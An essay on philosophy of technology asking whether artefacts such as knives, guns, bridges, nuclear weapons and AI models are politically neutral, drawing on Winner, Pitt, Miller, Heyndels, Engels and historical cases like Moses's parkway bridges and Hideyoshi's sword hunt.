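# Neutral Tools and Inherently Political Technologies: Knives, Nuclear Weapons and AI

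## What it means to call a technology political

Philosophers and social scientists disagree over whether technical objects are political in themselves or only through the people who use them. According to the value-neutrality thesis, artefacts have no values, and only their uses can be judged. Defenders of the thesis usually cite hand tools, while critics often cite nuclear weapons. Both sides now also argue about artificial intelligence (AI).

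At one end of the range of opinion, the linguist Noam Chomsky called technology "basically neutral" in *The Purpose of Education*, a filmed talk for a London conference in January 2012. He compared it to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or, by a torturer, to crush a skull. At the other end, the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that "the atom bomb is an inherently political artifact". He argued that something so lethal must be controlled by a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command, whatever kind of state owns it.

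Chomsky and Winner contradict each other only if Chomsky's remark covers every technology. He was talking about education and the internet, and what is true of a hammer may not apply to a bomb. One person can own and use a hammer without anyone's orders or cooperation. Winner called the bomb a special case and never held that all technologies resemble it.

Chomsky's position is also narrower than the slogan. When the interviewer John Malkin, in *Technology in a Free Society*, asked him whether digital devices were still shaped by their military origins, he allowed that some technology serves a harmful purpose from the start, and gave research on biological warfare as a hypothetical example. He used the hammer again when discussing automation with Uruguay's former president José Mujica in *Noam Chomsky and José Mujica on the Double Edged Sword of Automation*, from a 2025 book. He then turned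 to the historian David Noble, who had studied two rival ways of automating machine tools, one that left control with skilled mechanics and one that moved it to corporate management. Noble's research concerns how engineers build a machine, before anybody uses it, and Winner cites the same research in support of his own view.

### Winner's two kinds of case

Winner defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. The definition covers ships' crews and factory floors as well as parliaments. Calling a technology political in this sense means that who commands whom depends partly on the technology itself. Winner (2020) recalled in *The Whale and the Reactor* that many social scientists dismissed the idea as a blunder when he first raised it.

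Winner separates two kinds of case. In the milder kind, which can be called politics by design, the design or arrangement of a device settles some issue in a community, and a different design would have settled it differently. Noble's machine tools are an example. The two systems had similar electronic and mechanical parts, but the choice between them mattered a great deal to the struggle between managers and workers. Nobody needs to have planned the effect. Winner thinks the buildings and buses that shut disabled people out of public life were mostly the result of neglect.

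Inherently political technologies are more troubling than those that are political by design. No alternative design would make a significant difference, and a socialist government would face the same constraints as a capitalist one. The main decision is therefore whether to adopt the technology at all. When a technology is political by design, a society can still debate most of the political questions after adopting it.

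Winner adds that a single technology can have both flexible and intractable features, so the question "is this technology political?" is often too coarse, and one has to ask it about each feature.

The claim that a technology is inherently political has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, the technology requires a certain political arrangement, roughly as a car requires wheels. Winner specifies that this necessity is practical, not logical. A car without wheels is conceivable, but it won't run. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, take this as a sign that his essay is about states of affairs that an outside observer could describe and check. In the weaker version, the technology is strongly compatible with a political arrangement but could work without it.

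Two grades may be too few, and Longo and Coeckelbergh point to a finer scale from the sociologist Jenny Davis, on which artefacts may demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. The grade can also differ between people. A low bridge, for example, allows people in cars to pass but refuses people on buses.

Winner also distinguishes internal conditions, which are relations of authority among the people who run the technology, from external conditions, which are relations of authority in the society around it. Combining the two distinctions gives four possible claims. The examples below all come from Winner's essay, which attributes them to Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, the environmentalist Denis Hayes, the business historian Alfred Chandler, and advocates of solar energy in the 1970s.

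| | Internal (among those who run it) | External (in the society around it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | A cotton mill stops unless its workers keep fixed hours and obey the people in charge (Engels) | Safe reliance on nuclear power may be possible only in a totalitarian state (Hayes) |
| **Strongly compatible** | Railways run well under a hierarchy of salaried managers, though other arrangements might also work (Chandler's evidence, cautiously read) | Solar panels suit a decentralised, democratic society but do not demand one (solar advocates) |

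Winner places only Engels and the solar advocates in this scheme. Placing Hayes and Chandler there is an interpretation, and Chandler's place is less secure. Chandler wrote that railways "demanded" their managers, whereas Winner grants only that the evidence shows a high degree of compatibility and leaves open whether this amounts to a requirement.

Like the cotton mill, the atom bomb requires a particular form of authority within the organisation that runs it. Winner says that the organisation in charge of nuclear weapons must be authoritarian, and that democracies have to work to stop its habits from spreading to the rest of public life. He does not say that a country with nuclear weapons must become authoritarian, though the phrase "inherently political" can easily be read that way.

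The strong and weak versions also call for different evidence. One working counterexample refutes a claim that a technology requires certain political arrangements, but a claim of strong compatibility allows exceptions, so testing it means comparing many cases. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) compares two histories of coal. Timothy Mitchell traced mass democracy in Europe and North America partly to coal, because miners, railwaymen and dockers could paralyse the economy and so win concessions such as the vote. In Victor Seow's history of the Chinese coal city of Fushun, Imperial Japan, the Chinese Nationalists and the Chinese Communists ran the city in turn, and all of them used coal to serve a technocratic state. China's present lead in solar power and batteries raises the same doubt about the solar advocates' hopes, which Winner did not share even in 1980.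 These cases don't strictly refute a claim of compatibility, but if a tendency fails to appear across a whole region, it becomes hard to say what the claim still predicts.

### Moral and political neutrality

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates the neutrality thesis with a knife, which can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. As Miller formulates it, the thesis is that technology is "morally and politically neutral". These are separate claims, because a technology can be neutral in one of these senses but not the other.

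Moral neutrality concerns values such as fairness or safety, while political neutrality concerns power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* similarly distinguishes ethics, which concerns whether the actions of individuals are right or wrong, from political philosophy, which concerns collective decisions and the institutions that make them. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reads the moral neutrality thesis as the claim that technological artefacts necessarily embody no moral values. To refute it, a critic needs only one possible artefact that does embody them, and can concede that hammers do not.

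Embodying a value is different from being political. Miller argues that a road sign warning of danger embodies the value of safety, partly through physical features such as its shape and the way it reflects headlights. Yet the sign hardly affects who governs whom. If Plato was right that a ship at sea needs one captain and an obedient crew, then the ship does bring an arrangement of authority with it, though that arrangement isn't necessarily bad.

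The bomb is more like the ship in this respect. A strict chain of command may be the best one can hope for once the weapons exist. Someone could accept Winner's sentence about the bomb whether they think nuclear deterrence is justified or monstrous, because it describes how people must organise themselves and leaves open whether they should have built the bomb.

### A nuclear weapon, in a museum and in an arsenal

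A nuclear weapon is a bomb that gets its energy from atomic nuclei rather than a chemical reaction. In a fission weapon, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction that lasts about a millionth of a second. Only certain materials can sustain this reaction, and bombs use either plutonium, which is made in reactors, or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapon designers generally want around 90 per cent. Thermonuclear weapons use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen isotopes, which allows much larger yields.

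A bomb's yield is the energy of its explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT. It held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which less than one kilogram underwent fission. The city estimates that about 140,000 people had died by the end of that year. One of the largest conventional bombs in the American arsenal has a yield of about 11 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Many modern warheads have yields of 100 to several hundred kilotons, and the largest test, by the Soviet Union in 1961, reached about 50 megatons, or 50 million tons.

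These figures make it plausible that a bomb, unlike a hammer, cannot be left unattended. But the controls it needs depend on its condition and use. An empty bomb casing in a museum contains no fissile material and needs only a curator and the usual rules for exhibits. An intact warhead in a bunker needs guards, records and a short list of people with access. A deployed arsenal needs all of these, plus command and control, meaning the people, rules and devices that decide whether a weapon can be used and by whom.

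Winner partly acknowledges the point. He writes that the bomb requires hierarchy for as long as it exists at all, yet he ends the essay by remarking that a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker. He could think both because a stored warhead is still worth stealing, while a docked ship is nearly harmless.

Philosophers distinguish between an artefact, which is the made object, and a sociotechnical system. Heyndels takes a definition of the system from the engineer Stephen Kline: a combination of hardware and people designed to do what people could not do unaided. Heyndels notes that the neutrality thesis is much harder to defend about systems, because they include people, who have values.

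If "the bomb" means the whole arsenal, including its officers and launch procedures, then the statement that the bomb has a chain of command is true by definition and uninformative. Winner's claim has content only if "the bomb" means the physical device, and the claim is that people cannot keep and use that device safely under any looser arrangement. Testing this requires looking at how nuclear states have organised command.

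### An AI model, on a disk and in service

The AI systems now at the centre of public argument are mostly large neural networks. Such a model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers go through an enormous body of text and other data, repeatedly measuring the error in the model's predictions and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. Developers then usually train the model further on examples and feedback to make it useful and to restrain some kinds of behaviour.

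Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, shows the quantities involved, though the most capable models of today need considerably more. Its largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

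Meta used up to 16,000 specialised chips to train the model. Running it takes only about two operations per weight for each token, so a thousand-token answer takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Training used as much computation as about 47 billion such answers.

All this produces a file of about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single hard drive. A compressed version runs on one server with eight of those chips. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, which means Meta published the file and anyone with the hardware can run it. Companies that keep their weights private sell access over the internet. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not its weights are public. Copying a model costs little more than the storage, whereas every additional bomb needs its own fissile material.

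An AI model is also distinct from the system around it. The model's weights do nothing by themselves on a disk. When the model is in service, that system includes chips, electricity, engineers, users and somebody who decides what the model may do.

Scholars disagree about which side of Winner's line AI falls on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, Risse compares AI to traffic infrastructure, which can serve a whole population or cut part of it off, and contrasts it with atomic energy. He argues that AI can strengthen democracy if people make the right efforts. In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) hold that AI in government is inherently political because it needs data, expertise and infrastructure, and these needs require a new governance structure and attract partnerships with private firms.

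This disagreement arises partly because they ask different questions about AI. Risse asks how people could design AI to serve public debate and the distribution of power, while Keymolen and van der Haak ask what a government must have in place before it can run AI at all. Both could be right on Winner's account, which allows one technology to be flexible in some features and rigid in others. "Requires" is also a stronger claim than "attracts", and evidence for one will not necessarily support the other.

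### Five mechanisms

A technology could affect a society's politics in at least five ways. For example, its design may favour some people over others, running it may call for a particular kind of authority, or its cost may restrict it to a few owners, who then hold power over everyone else.

The remaining two fit less neatly into Winner's scheme. A weapon changes relations between rivals because when one state acquires it, others must decide how to respond, and no state fully controls the resulting arrangement. Winner distinguished internal from external conditions with a single society in mind, so his distinction does not obviously cover relations between states. Civil and military uses may also overlap. For example, an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel could also make bomb material, so any attempt to control the weapon also affects ordinary industry. Kitchen knives have both peaceful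 and violent uses too, but states do not monitor them through inspections.

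## The neutral tool: knives, hammers and guns

Most people who call technology neutral do so in passing, as Chomsky did with his hammer. The philosopher Joseph Pitt is one of the few who have argued the point at length, in a chapter of *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, edited by Kroes and Verbeek (2014). Its title, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", comes from a bumper sticker of the National Rifle Association, a US lobby for gun owners. Pitt thinks the slogan sets up a false choice, because guns do nothing by themselves and people rarely kill with their bare hands, but he still blames only the people.

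### Pitt's argument

For Pitt, a value is an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates what a person or group does. Someone who tries to be honest holds honesty as a value, even if they sometimes lie. Miller reconstructs the rest of the argument in three steps, which come to this:

1. An artefact embodies a value, in any sense worth discussing, only if people can identify that value empirically from the artefact.
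2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Defining a value as somebody's endorsement makes the argument for neutrality circular, because the definition already rules out a bridge or gun having one. Heyndels points out that a value is better understood as the thing people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, than as the act of endorsing it. It is then at least an open question whether an artefact can promote or violate fairness.

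Pitt spends most of his effort on the second premise, using an example from Winner. Winner had written that the New York planner Robert Moses built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, to keep poor and Black passengers away from the beaches. Later writers dispute the story, but Pitt's challenge would stand even if it were true. He imagines looking at a bridge's blueprint and asks the critic to point to the value in it. The critic might point to the clearance, but that is one number among many, and Pitt asks why it should contain Moses's prejudice when the others, such as the depth of the roadbed, do not. He argues that nobody can see the value in the finished bridge either, because only stone and pavement are visible there, and values have no colour or weight.

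Pitt also has a fallback argument, which he says he has defended more seriously than the strong version. He argues that even if objects could contain values, nobody could tell whose values a device contained, because every decision involves values and a great many people make decisions about a device before it reaches the market. His example is the football stadium at his own university. The president may see prestige in it, while the players see a route to a professional career.

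The fallback argument is weaker than it seems, because a single decision can explain one feature of a bridge even though the whole bridge may be the product of hundreds. If Moses would have had the bridges built higher had he wanted buses on the parkways, then his wish to keep buses off explains their height, regardless of what the paving contractor wanted.

Saying that a value is built into an object is not trivial either, because objects outlast the opinions of the people who made them. Miller's example is the New York subway, whose builders made little provision for disabled passengers. Public attitudes have changed since then, but making the whole system accessible would mean digging much of it up and moving water, power and communication lines, which would cost a city far more than repealing a discriminatory rule.

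### The sea dike and the knife

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, try to specify when an artefact embodies a value. They focus on final values such as safety, which are worth having for their own sake, because nobody disputes that artefacts are useful as means. They argue that the artefact's designed features must be able to bring the value about, and must have this ability because somebody designed the artefact for that purpose.

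A sea dike meets the condition. Its function is to keep the people behind it safe from flooding, and the legal standards engineers follow in designing dikes are based on the value of safety. A knife does not meet the condition, because its function is to cut. Cutting bread may contribute to someone's health, but one can say what a knife is for without mentioning health. Kroes and van de Poel treat the hygrometer the same way, since its function is to measure humidity, even if a museum uses it to protect paintings.

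They also separate the value an artefact embodies from the value it realises in use. A speed bump embodies traffic safety even if somebody installs it on a racing circuit, where drivers try to take it as fast as they can. They can therefore accept, as neutralists often point out, that people can use almost anything for almost any purpose, and still claim that some things have a value built in.

It also suggests an answer to the blueprint challenge. The height of a dike is only a number on a drawing, like the clearance of a bridge, but anyone who also reads the flood standard can see why that height was chosen and can distinguish it from numbers chosen for other reasons. The drawing alone doesn't show this, but few empirical questions can be settled by looking at a single document.

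The contrast between the dike and the knife is less clear than it seems. One could say that a dike merely holds back water and people use it for safety, just as a knife merely cuts. Kroes and van de Poel can reply that safety shapes the design of dikes, which seems right. But then whether an object embodies safety depends on its particular design, not on what kind of object it is. A knife with a guard to stop the hand slipping onto the blade would embody safety in a small way.

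Guns are harder still for this account, because two pistols that work in the same way could embody different values if one was designed to protect its owner and the other to kill people. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) raises two related problems for any account that rests on designers' intentions. Those intentions are often difficult to discover, and a value fixed at the design stage cannot change afterwards.

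### Finding values in features and functions

Miller offers a test that relies less on knowing the designer's intentions. Under this test, an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to effectively perform a function laden with that value, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. He mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which prevent homeless people from lying down.

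Whether the bench passes the test depends heavily on the last condition. A city council could say that the bars are armrests that help older people stand up. If that is a reasonable justification, the bench fails the test, although the bars keep people from lying down just as effectively. Miller intends the principle only as a sufficient condition, so the bench may still embody a value. But designers who want to hide a purpose can usually find a second one to justify the design.

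A second purpose is much harder to find for the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, an example Miller takes from the philosopher Eric Katz. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, to burn bodies faster, and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. A critic could show Pitt these features in a furnace's blueprint, since they make sense only for disposing of very large numbers of people whose families would never receive the remains.

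Heyndels agrees with Miller that the neutrality thesis is false, but thinks that Miller's arguments against Pitt mostly fail. Miller challenged the first premise by imagining a blind woman who admires excellence in archery but cannot recognise an excellent archer. The archer is excellent even though the woman can't detect it. Heyndels replies that identifying something empirically doesn't have to mean seeing it. The woman might judge from the steadiness of the archer's draw, or from how the archer talks about the sport, and if she can't tell, other people can. Similarly, a programmer could discover from a social network's code that it promotes its owner's posts, even though most users could not. Miller also argued that built-in values work best when nobody notices them, but Heyndels thinks this shows only that they are hard to identify.

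Miller had disputed the second premise, arguing that some artefacts, such as his road sign, display their values and that no message can exist without some material to carry it. Heyndels answers that a defender of neutrality can accept both points and still say that the metal means nothing by itself and that the people who read the sign supply the meaning.

Heyndels argues that artefacts have functions as well as physical properties. When Pitt asks what a value weighs, he treats a bridge as a physical object with a mass, a shape and a location, which leaves out what makes it a bridge. Similarly, nobody can explain why a hammer is bad or broken from its mass and shape alone, without saying what it is supposed to do. Researchers often identify functions empirically. Biologists found out what hearts do, and historians use documents to establish what a planner wanted from a bridge. Heyndels concludes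 that if the intended function is morally good or bad, and most of the actual use agrees with it, identifying the function also identifies the value. Because he counts later use as well as the original intention, the value can change on his account. His example is dynamite, which people came to use for killing, although most accounts say that Alfred Nobel never intended this.

This settles the question about colours and weights, but the step from functions to values is less secure. Pitt grants that Moses's wishes may have put certain structures in place, and denies only that the structures therefore have his values. He could likewise say that the documents prove what the furnaces were for, but that the evil belonged to the people who ordered and built them. Heyndels says that the values in artefacts derive from human action and that people remain the proper targets of blame. They agree, then,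 that someone can build a purpose into an object and that the object may go on serving it. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether to call this "embodying a value".

Calling a technology neutral can still have consequences. Miller quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later armaments minister, who wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their tasks, and that the apparent moral neutrality of technology had left them without scruples. An engineer who thinks a death camp is evil by design has a reason not to build it at all, whereas one who thinks it is neutral until somebody uses it has a reason to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones.

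Heyndels also wants some unintended harms to count against a technology's neutrality. In 2009 two people posted a video of a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels argues that such products go against fairness because they contribute to social inequality, whatever their makers intended. But he admits that almost any object contributes something to a huge number of larger systems. A kitchen knife, for example, plays a part in domestic violence as well as in cooking. Without some threshold for how much an object must contribute, the knife would no longer be neutral, and the contrast with the dike would disappear.

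Critics don't need to go that far, because one furnace is enough to refute Pitt's thesis even if knives and hammers are neutral.

### What a gun does to its holder

A gun is harder to classify than a knife or a furnace. Verbeek (2008), in *Morality in Design*, argues that technologies shape how people perceive a situation and what they can do in it, even when nobody planned this. A gun "constitutes the person holding the gun as a potential gunman", he writes, and the opponent as a potential victim. He attributes the agency in a shooting to the shooter and the gun together.

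The philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers objected that a court would then have to imprison the pistol along with the murderer. Verbeek replied in 2014 that a thing can help shape an action without being to blame for it, and that people take more responsibility for their tools once they understand this.

Miller has a different doubt, based on his own experience. He carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of non-combat military service and never felt like a potential gunman. The rifle felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager. Canada felt like a superhero and knew that he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller asks which of these experiences is supposed to reveal the truth about guns. In an article in the magazine Sapiens, residents of a Haitian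 community describe something closer to Canada's experience, saying that boys there "were not the same" after touching a gun.

These accounts are compatible if the effect depends on the setting. The army gave Miller his rifle and told him when he could use it, while Canada had his own gun in a violent neighbourhood. Verbeek could accept this, since he holds that a technology has effects only in relation to people. But the more the setting explains, the less their experiences show about guns themselves, and a handful of testimonies is too few to show how common either reaction is.

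Verbeek also has a simpler argument that avoids this problem. Fewer fights, he argues, would end in murder in a society without guns. This claim is about rates of death, so it could be true even if every gun owner felt as Miller did. The philosophers Peterson and Spahn, whom Tollon discusses, make a similar point with an invented case. A terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, believing it contains a small atomic bomb. If it does, ten million people die, and if the suitcase is empty, nobody is hurt. The terrorist has the same intention and makes the same movement in both cases. Peterson and Spahn conclude that it is implausible to say technology never affects the moral evaluation of an action, and they defend only a weak form of the neutrality thesis. Even on this weak form, it matters a great deal how much harm a weapon lets one person do.

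### Why hand tools are politically undemanding

The sea dike brings with it an arrangement of power as well as a value. A dike fails if one neighbour lets a stretch of it collapse, so everyone behind it depends on everyone else's maintenance. By the thirteenth century, Dutch landowners were forming water boards to organise the work, and these boards could raise money and fine people who neglected their share.

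A knife or hammer needs no such organisation. One person can make a knife from flint or scrap steel. A factory-made kitchen knife does depend on mines, steelworks and shops, but its buyer doesn't have to join or obey any of them, and needs little more than a sharpening stone to maintain it. The knife does nothing until somebody picks it up, which is already less true of AI agents. Its owner can use it without a crew or supervisor, so in Winner's terms it imposes no internal conditions.

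The limited harm a knife can do matters just as much. A knife reaches only as far as the holder's arm and usually wounds one person at a time, while others can run away or intervene. A society can therefore allow knives in nearly every kitchen, knowing that some people will misuse them, and rely mainly on the police and courts to deal with those cases. Many countries restrict the sale and carrying of knives. In Britain, for example, it is an offence to carry most kinds in public without a good reason. But households can still keep kitchen knives without supervision.

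People can commit enormous crimes with hand tools when they act together. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs. Militias and local officials organised the killing with the help of radio broadcasts. The machetes were ordinary farm tools, and farming with them had not required such organisation. Killing on this scale did, because one person with a machete can kill only a few people. The limit on what one person can do with a hand tool therefore does not guarantee that an armed population will do little harm.

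### Japan's sword hunt

Rulers have gone to great trouble to control blades, which suggests that blades have political importance. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was completing the unification of Japan, ordered his officials to confiscate swords, spears, bows and firearms from farmers. He explained in his edict that armed farmers were slow to pay their taxes and likely to rebel. He promised that the metal would be made into nails and bolts for a great Buddha in Kyoto, which would benefit the farmers in the next life, and that they would prosper in this one if they kept to their farming tools. In 1591 he also forbade soldiers to become farmers or townsmen, and farmers to leave their fields for trade.

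The sword hunt is good evidence that the distribution of weapons affects who can govern, but poor evidence that swords bring a particular form of government with them. Before 1588, leagues of villagers, armed Buddhist temples and the armies of great lords had all fought with the same kinds of weapon under very different kinds of authority. Hideyoshi had to send officials from village to village because swords did not by themselves keep power in the hands of his warriors. He wanted to stop villages from fielding armed groups against him, and he let farmers keep their sickles, even though a sickle can also kill a person.

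The hunt may not have removed most of the weapons. The historian Fujiki Hisashi argued that villages kept a great many, and that the more lasting change was in who could wear swords as a mark of rank. If he was right, warriors ruled for more than two centuries over villages that still had blades, which would be hard to explain if access to a sword were enough to make people politically equal.

George Orwell made the more ambitious claim that cheap and expensive weapons favour different kinds of society. The essay *On Guns and other Devices* applies a version of this claim to Japan. Samurai learned to fight with swords from childhood, and their skill helped keep them in power. A gun allowed an untrained commoner to kill a samurai, so the Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled from 1603, collected guns and took control of gunmakers. The essay concludes that swords and guns have opposite political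 implications.

This has some force as a claim of strong compatibility, since guns lower the barrier of years of training. But the sword hunt came first, and it took swords from farmers as well as guns. If skill had been enough to protect the warriors, Hideyoshi could have left the farmers their swords. Guns did not reliably favour equality either. *On Guns and other Devices* itself notes that they helped to unify the country under a strong central government.

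The same essay cites the citizen army with rifles that put down a samurai rebellion after Japan reopened to the world. In the largest samurai rebellion, in 1877, the samurai had rifles too, but they relied increasingly on their swords as they ran short of ammunition. The government was by then much better able to provide cartridges. One person can own and fire a rifle without help, but an army of riflemen depends on whoever makes and delivers its ammunition.

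## When a technology is said to require authority

Many technologies need more coordination than a rifle does, and some writers conclude that these technologies require bosses under any political system. This claim is easy to confuse with politics by design.

### Bridges and moulding machines

The best-known example of politics by design is Robert Moses's parkway bridges. Winner wrote that about two hundred overpasses on Long Island were unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for twelve-foot buses. The parkways led to Jones Beach, the public park that Moses opened in 1929. He also vetoed a railway branch to the park.

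Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*, which offers thin evidence for it. According to a Washington Post fact check quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, the only source Caro's notes list for the order to build low is Sidney Shapiro, a close associate of Moses and former chief engineer. Shapiro spoke on the understanding that Caro would use nothing while he was alive. Caro's other witness, a regional planner, noticed the low bridges decades later and inferred the motive.

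In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Joerges (1999) made the more basic objection that Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to. Parkways were recreational roads, and park authorities across the United States kept trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles off them. Joerges found one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus lobby won access after a long argument. Black New Yorkers could also reach the Long Island beaches by other routes, although price kept some people away. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island.

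*Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999), in the same issue of the journal, included a bus timetable for Jones Beach. Berry (2015) recalled on a mailing list for historians of computing that Woolgar and Cooper had discussed with the editor publishing the timetable alone, as the shortest refutation ever. But the timetable appeared seventy years after the beach opened, so it is poor evidence about the 1920s, and buses could have come by local roads. Woolgar and Cooper did not think it settled the matter either. They called the story an urban legend and doubted that anyone could ever establish what Moses intended.

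Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared the heights of twenty original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of twenty on other parkways of about the same period. The Southern State bridges were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella had doubted the story before measuring the bridges, but afterwards he concluded that Shapiro was right.

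His figures are good evidence that the bridges were unusually low, but they don't show that the difference kept out many buses. The Saw Mill had the highest average clearance of the parkways he compared, at 123.2 inches. The historian Peter Shulman pointed out that a bus today is about 118 inches tall and needs some room to spare, so it could not safely use the Saw Mill either, though he did not know how tall buses were in the 1920s. Winner's twelve-foot buses would have hit the average bridge on both roads. According to the historian Kenneth Jackson, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design gave a different explanation for their height, which was that low bridges cost less.

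The bridges keep tall vehicles out, whatever Moses wanted. Latour (2022) doubts that anyone can infer a designer's intention from a design, but he grants that Moses discriminated against trucks, because this was written in the plans. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, describes the bridges as physically enforcing the legal restriction on commercial vehicles. In April 2018 a coach full of students hit a Southern State overpass, and dozens of people were hurt. The bridges would matter most if New York wanted to allow buses on its parkways, because it would have to rebuild the bridges as well as repeal the ban.

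But the effect on beachgoers is as doubtful as the motive, because the ban would have kept buses off the parkways even if the bridges had been higher. *The Public Thing* accepts that Winner's version is wrong but says the story still illustrates how artefacts can have political consequences, intended or not. The story does illustrate this idea but is weak evidence for it.

The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, is better evidence for Winner's argument. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and roughly 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Two researchers who studied the case found that the machine's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry, so the example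 does not depend on anyone's motives.

Motive matters in the case of Cyrus McCormick II, who owned a reaping machine factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s he was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders, and he spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings than the skilled moulders had, at a higher cost. The company abandoned them after three years, by which time the union had been destroyed. Winner relies here on the historian Robert Ozanne, who found that McCormick had written that he wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men".

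The financial loss alone proves little about McCormick's motive, since the machines were largely untested and he may have hoped they would be profitable. His own words are stronger evidence. But moulding machines do not rule out a union, because unskilled workers can organise too. The machines were useful against this particular union then, and a different owner could have installed them on different terms.

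### Engels's mill, railway and ship

If a technology is inherently political, replacing the owner should change very little. Engels, in *On Authority* (1872), made this the centre of his argument against anarchists, who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He asked them to suppose that a revolution had already removed the capitalists and that the workers owned the land and the factories. By authority he meant the imposition of another person's will on ours. His argument about a cotton-spinning mill runs roughly as follows:

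1. Cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, before it becomes thread, and a steam engine drives the machines.
2. The mill can work only if everyone keeps the same hours and follows common decisions about materials and methods.
3. Some workers will disagree with these decisions and will have to follow them anyway.
4. Following a decision against one's own will is submission to authority, even if the decision came from a vote.
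5. The mill therefore needs authority, whoever owns it.

Engels's claim is milder than Winner's summary of it, in which workers must subordinate themselves to the persons in charge. Engels allows either a delegate or, "if possible", a majority vote to settle questions in each branch of the work. On a railway, too, the "dominant will" can belong to a committee that carries out the majority's decisions. He insists on obedience to one person only on a ship at sea "in time of danger".

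Engels doesn't explain why his three cases differ, but the time available for a decision would explain much of the difference. Mill workers can vote this week on next week's hours. Railway workers can agree on a timetable in advance, although somebody has to act quickly when a train breaks down. A ship's crew in a storm may have only seconds to decide.

The anarchists answered that workers give their delegate a commission, not authority, and Engels mocked them for changing only the name. But workers who can recall a delegate are in a different position from workers who cannot dismiss an owner, even if both have to start at six in the morning. This difference is political by Winner's definition of politics, but Engels's definition of authority is too broad to distinguish the two cases. Winner also notes that Marx, in *Capital*, expected modern machinery to make the hierarchical division of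 labour obsolete, which is hard to reconcile with his collaborator's essay.

### Chandler's railways and the missing premise

Alfred Chandler reached a similar conclusion from business records in *The Visible Hand* (1977). A railway had to run trains on time over long distances and maintain its locomotives, track and stations, so it needed managers in each area and executives above them to coordinate and evaluate their work. One of his examples is the Western Railroad in Massachusetts, where two passenger trains collided head-on in 1841. The company responded by setting out who was responsible for each stretch of line and who reported to whom.

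Chandler shows that small family firms, the usual form of business until then, could not do this work in most cases. This is much weaker evidence that a railway whose employees elect its managers could not do it, because he did not consider that alternative.

His argument also needs a premise about what railways are for. He wrote that managers were necessary for the "safe, regular, reliable movement of goods and passengers". A company that ran only one slow train a day could do without most of them. The full argument is that a railway must run safely and efficiently, that it can do so only under a hierarchy of managers, and that it must therefore have one. Historians and engineers can investigate whether safety and efficiency require the hierarchy, but how much safety and efficiency people should want, and what they should give up for it, is a question of values.

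Winner says that deciding whether Plato was right about ships, or Chandler about large systems, requires weighing practical necessity against other moral claims, such as the idea that it is good for sailors to share in the command of their ship. He complains that modern societies rarely do this, because someone can always reply that "that's no way to run a railroad".

The reply is better in some cases than in others. A mill that lets its workers come and go as they like loses some thread, but a railway that lets its signalmen do so will kill passengers. The atom bomb is Winner's strongest case partly because almost nobody would accept looser control of it in exchange for a more democratic chain of command.

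### Three questions to ask

When a technology and a form of authority regularly appear together, Winner asks whether the link comes from "intractable properties in the things themselves" or from a ruling group pursuing its own purposes. He gives no procedure for finding out, but his examples suggest three questions:

1. What property of the thing creates the demand for authority?
2. Does any working case run under a different kind of authority?
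3. Would a redesign remove the demand?

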